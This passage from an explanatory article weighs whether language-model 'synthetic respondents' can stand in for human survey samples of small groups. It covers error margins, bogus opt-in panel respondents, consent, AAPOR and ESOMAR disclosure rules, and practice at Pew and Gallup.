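Even with 100 people in each segment, the difference between two segments has a margin of error of about 14 points. A survey of that size can rule out a false gap of 40 points but can't confirm a real gap of 10. A researcher can still learn something about small gaps by asking many questions and counting how often the model gets the direction right.

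Replacing a niche sample with a language model is the riskiest use, and no published evidence yet justifies it. Convincing evidence would come from tests on several niche groups of a similar kind, with the model's predictions fixed before anyone interviewed the members. The model would also have to predict the groups' answers more accurately than the general population's figure does. If a group typically differs from the population by 10 points, the population figure is already as accurate as interviewing 25 members of the group.

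The buyer would then need to check the model on that group, ideally with 100 members and many questions. For a single question, interviewing people makes more sense, and they could also raise issues the questionnaire missed.

Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour propose a first check that doesn't need large amounts of human data. They test whether a model's answers are logically consistent and whether they match what stakeholders expect. A model that fails the consistency test is not worth checking further. The second test is harder to interpret for a niche group, because the client's expectations and the model's answers may reflect the same stereotype.

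### Adding synthetic members to a human sample

Some companies mix human and synthetic answers. Forrester's *Qualtrics X4 Highlights* describes a Qualtrics product that offers fully human, fully synthetic or hybrid panels, and recommends it for early exploratory work. Rothschild and colleagues warn that synthetic answers are riskier when they fill in groups with few or no respondents in the human data.

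Suppose a survey includes 20 members of a small group, and the researcher adds 180 synthetic respondents from a model that is 15 points off. The calculated margin of error falls from 22 points to 7, so the result looks more precise. But the typical error rises from about 11 points to 14, because the synthetic answers outnumber the human ones nine to one. Rectification avoids this problem by using the human answers to measure the model's error.

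### Faults in human panels

Real surveys, the alternative to synthetic samples, also have serious problems. In MIT Sloan's *Generative AI as a tool for market research*, John Horton, a professor at the school, argues that response rates have plummeted, answers take too long to arrive and quality is declining. He recommends using language models for informal insights that companies can refine later through formal research. His argument supports using the models to screen ideas, but not to replace the final survey.

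The quality problem is worst in opt-in panels, which let anyone sign up to take surveys for money. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, Courtney Kennedy, who leads Pew's methods work, describes "bogus respondents" who rush through surveys and tend to answer yes to everything. AI makes large-scale fraud easier. Kennedy calculates that someone with five automated accounts could earn $30,000 a month from opt-in panels, compared with $22 from Pew's panel, which selects people at random and surveys them less than twice a month.

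Opt-in panels can estimate the views of all adults fairly well, but they produce errors for young people and rare behaviors. Small groups are affected most because bogus respondents can outnumber the genuine members. If 2% of a panel's 10,000 respondents are bogus and claim to belong to every group, and 1% of the genuine respondents belong to a certain small group, the panel will appear to have 298 members of that group, of whom 200 are bogus. A synthetic sample that differed from those 298 answers might be closer to the truth.

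Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three ways to remove bogus respondents from a survey of 11,114 American adults: trap questions, a commercial screening system and matching names to voter records. Removing bogus respondents generally improved the data, but no single method reliably solved the problem. Matching names to voter records increased the error because it also removed genuine respondents.

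A fair test of a synthetic sample should compare it with the kind of survey the buyer would otherwise use. If that survey uses an opt-in panel, the test should count the panel's errors too. Random samples, such as Pew's, are a better benchmark for measuring the errors of both. A model can't make up for a bad panel if its corrections or digital twins are based on the same bogus answers.

### Speaking for people without asking them

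Accuracy is only part of Pew's objection to replacing respondents. Kennedy accepts that AI may come to imitate people's answers better, but argues that polls give people a voice and that the point of polling is to ask them. The Conversation similarly argues that synthetic respondents could weaken the connection between decision makers and the people their decisions affect. NORC's *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents* also argues that trustworthy research needs human data. Pew and NORC have an interest in the matter because they run their own human panels, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

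The objection is strongest for small groups. Suppose a city uses a model to find out what deaf residents think of a new bus system, and the model gets it wrong. The city has attributed an opinion to them without contacting any of them, so they may never find out or get a chance to correct it. A real survey can also misrepresent them, but at least some of them get to answer.

Defenders can reply that many surveys include too few deaf people to report their views, so a rough estimate might at least draw attention to them. It might also do harm, because readers could take a plausible number as a sign that deaf people had already been asked, whereas a blank would show that they still need to be.

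Pollsters have long used statistical models to estimate the views of people they didn't interview. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter present simulated responses as an extension of that tradition. Rothschild and colleagues point out that the older models start from people's answers to the survey and make their assumptions explicit, while a language model may go beyond any human data in ways that nobody can inspect. Better models and more testing could reduce the concern about accuracy, but simulated responses still wouldn't give people a say in decisions that affect them.

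Digital twins also raise a question of consent. The Insights Association, an American industry body, warns in *Code in Action* that people who agree to take part in a study may not expect researchers to use their answers to build simulations. It advises researchers to account for this in the wording of consent forms.

### Professional rules

AAPOR's members changed their ethics code in June 2026 to cover synthetic data. Under AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), AI-generated cases are not "participants", and members should not use the words "poll" or "survey" for data created by AI. When researchers release results, they must disclose:

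- what they used AI for, and how they generated any synthetic responses;
- how many human responses they collected;
- whether and how people checked the AI's output;
- the limitations of the AI tools.

These rules make it harder to pass off a synthetic sample as a poll, but they don't guarantee that the sample is accurate for any group. Researchers can comply by stating that information about validation is unavailable. They must give the total number of human responses immediately, but have 30 days after a request to provide the number for each subgroup. A reader could learn that 1,000 people took part without learning that only ten belonged to the group described in the headline.

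Rothschild and colleagues chose not to prescribe a validation method, because the right one depends on the task and will change with the technology. But they recommend including at least some human respondents whenever researchers use synthetic ones. AAPOR (2026) has stopped reviewing its code on a fixed five-year cycle and has set up a subcommittee to expand its guidance on AI.

ICC/Esomar (2025), the main international code for market research, requires researchers to tell clients when they use synthetic data or personas and how much human oversight there was. Researchers must also explain any ways the data fall short of representing the target group, and let clients arrange independent quality checks on request. A company buying a sample of a small group could use these rules to ask for the model's error on that group. But the code sets no maximum error and doesn't require a separate test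 for each group.

Buyers can consult other guidance. ESOMAR, the research association that co-writes the international code, has published 20 questions to ask suppliers of AI-based services. Britain's Market Research Society published *AI and Synthetic Data in Market Research* in 2025.

### What research firms do now

Pew experiments with synthetic responses but bases its published findings only on interviews with real people. Verian, a research company, accepts AI for some technical tasks but finds purely synthetic samples concerning, partly because small changes to a prompt can drastically alter the results. 50+1 (2026), a website that collects polls, excludes synthetic ones. It describes a "poll" release with a note at the bottom explaining that the respondents were AI agents.

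Gallup is testing the method more actively. Beginning in fall 2025, about 1,000 members of its randomly recruited panel gave in-depth interviews. Gallup used the interviews to build AI agents with Simile, the company co-founded by three of the researchers behind the interview-based digital twins. Marlar and Ritter report that the agents' answers came close enough to the general population's to justify more research, especially on subjects the interviews covered, but they don't give error figures.

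Gallup won't present simulated responses as human answers or use them for its published population estimates. Marlar and Ritter see potential for simulating hard-to-reach groups, but Gallup still has to test how well the agents reproduce differences between demographic groups. Testing the agents on niche groups would require recruiting many more members of those groups than a panel of 1,000 people contains.
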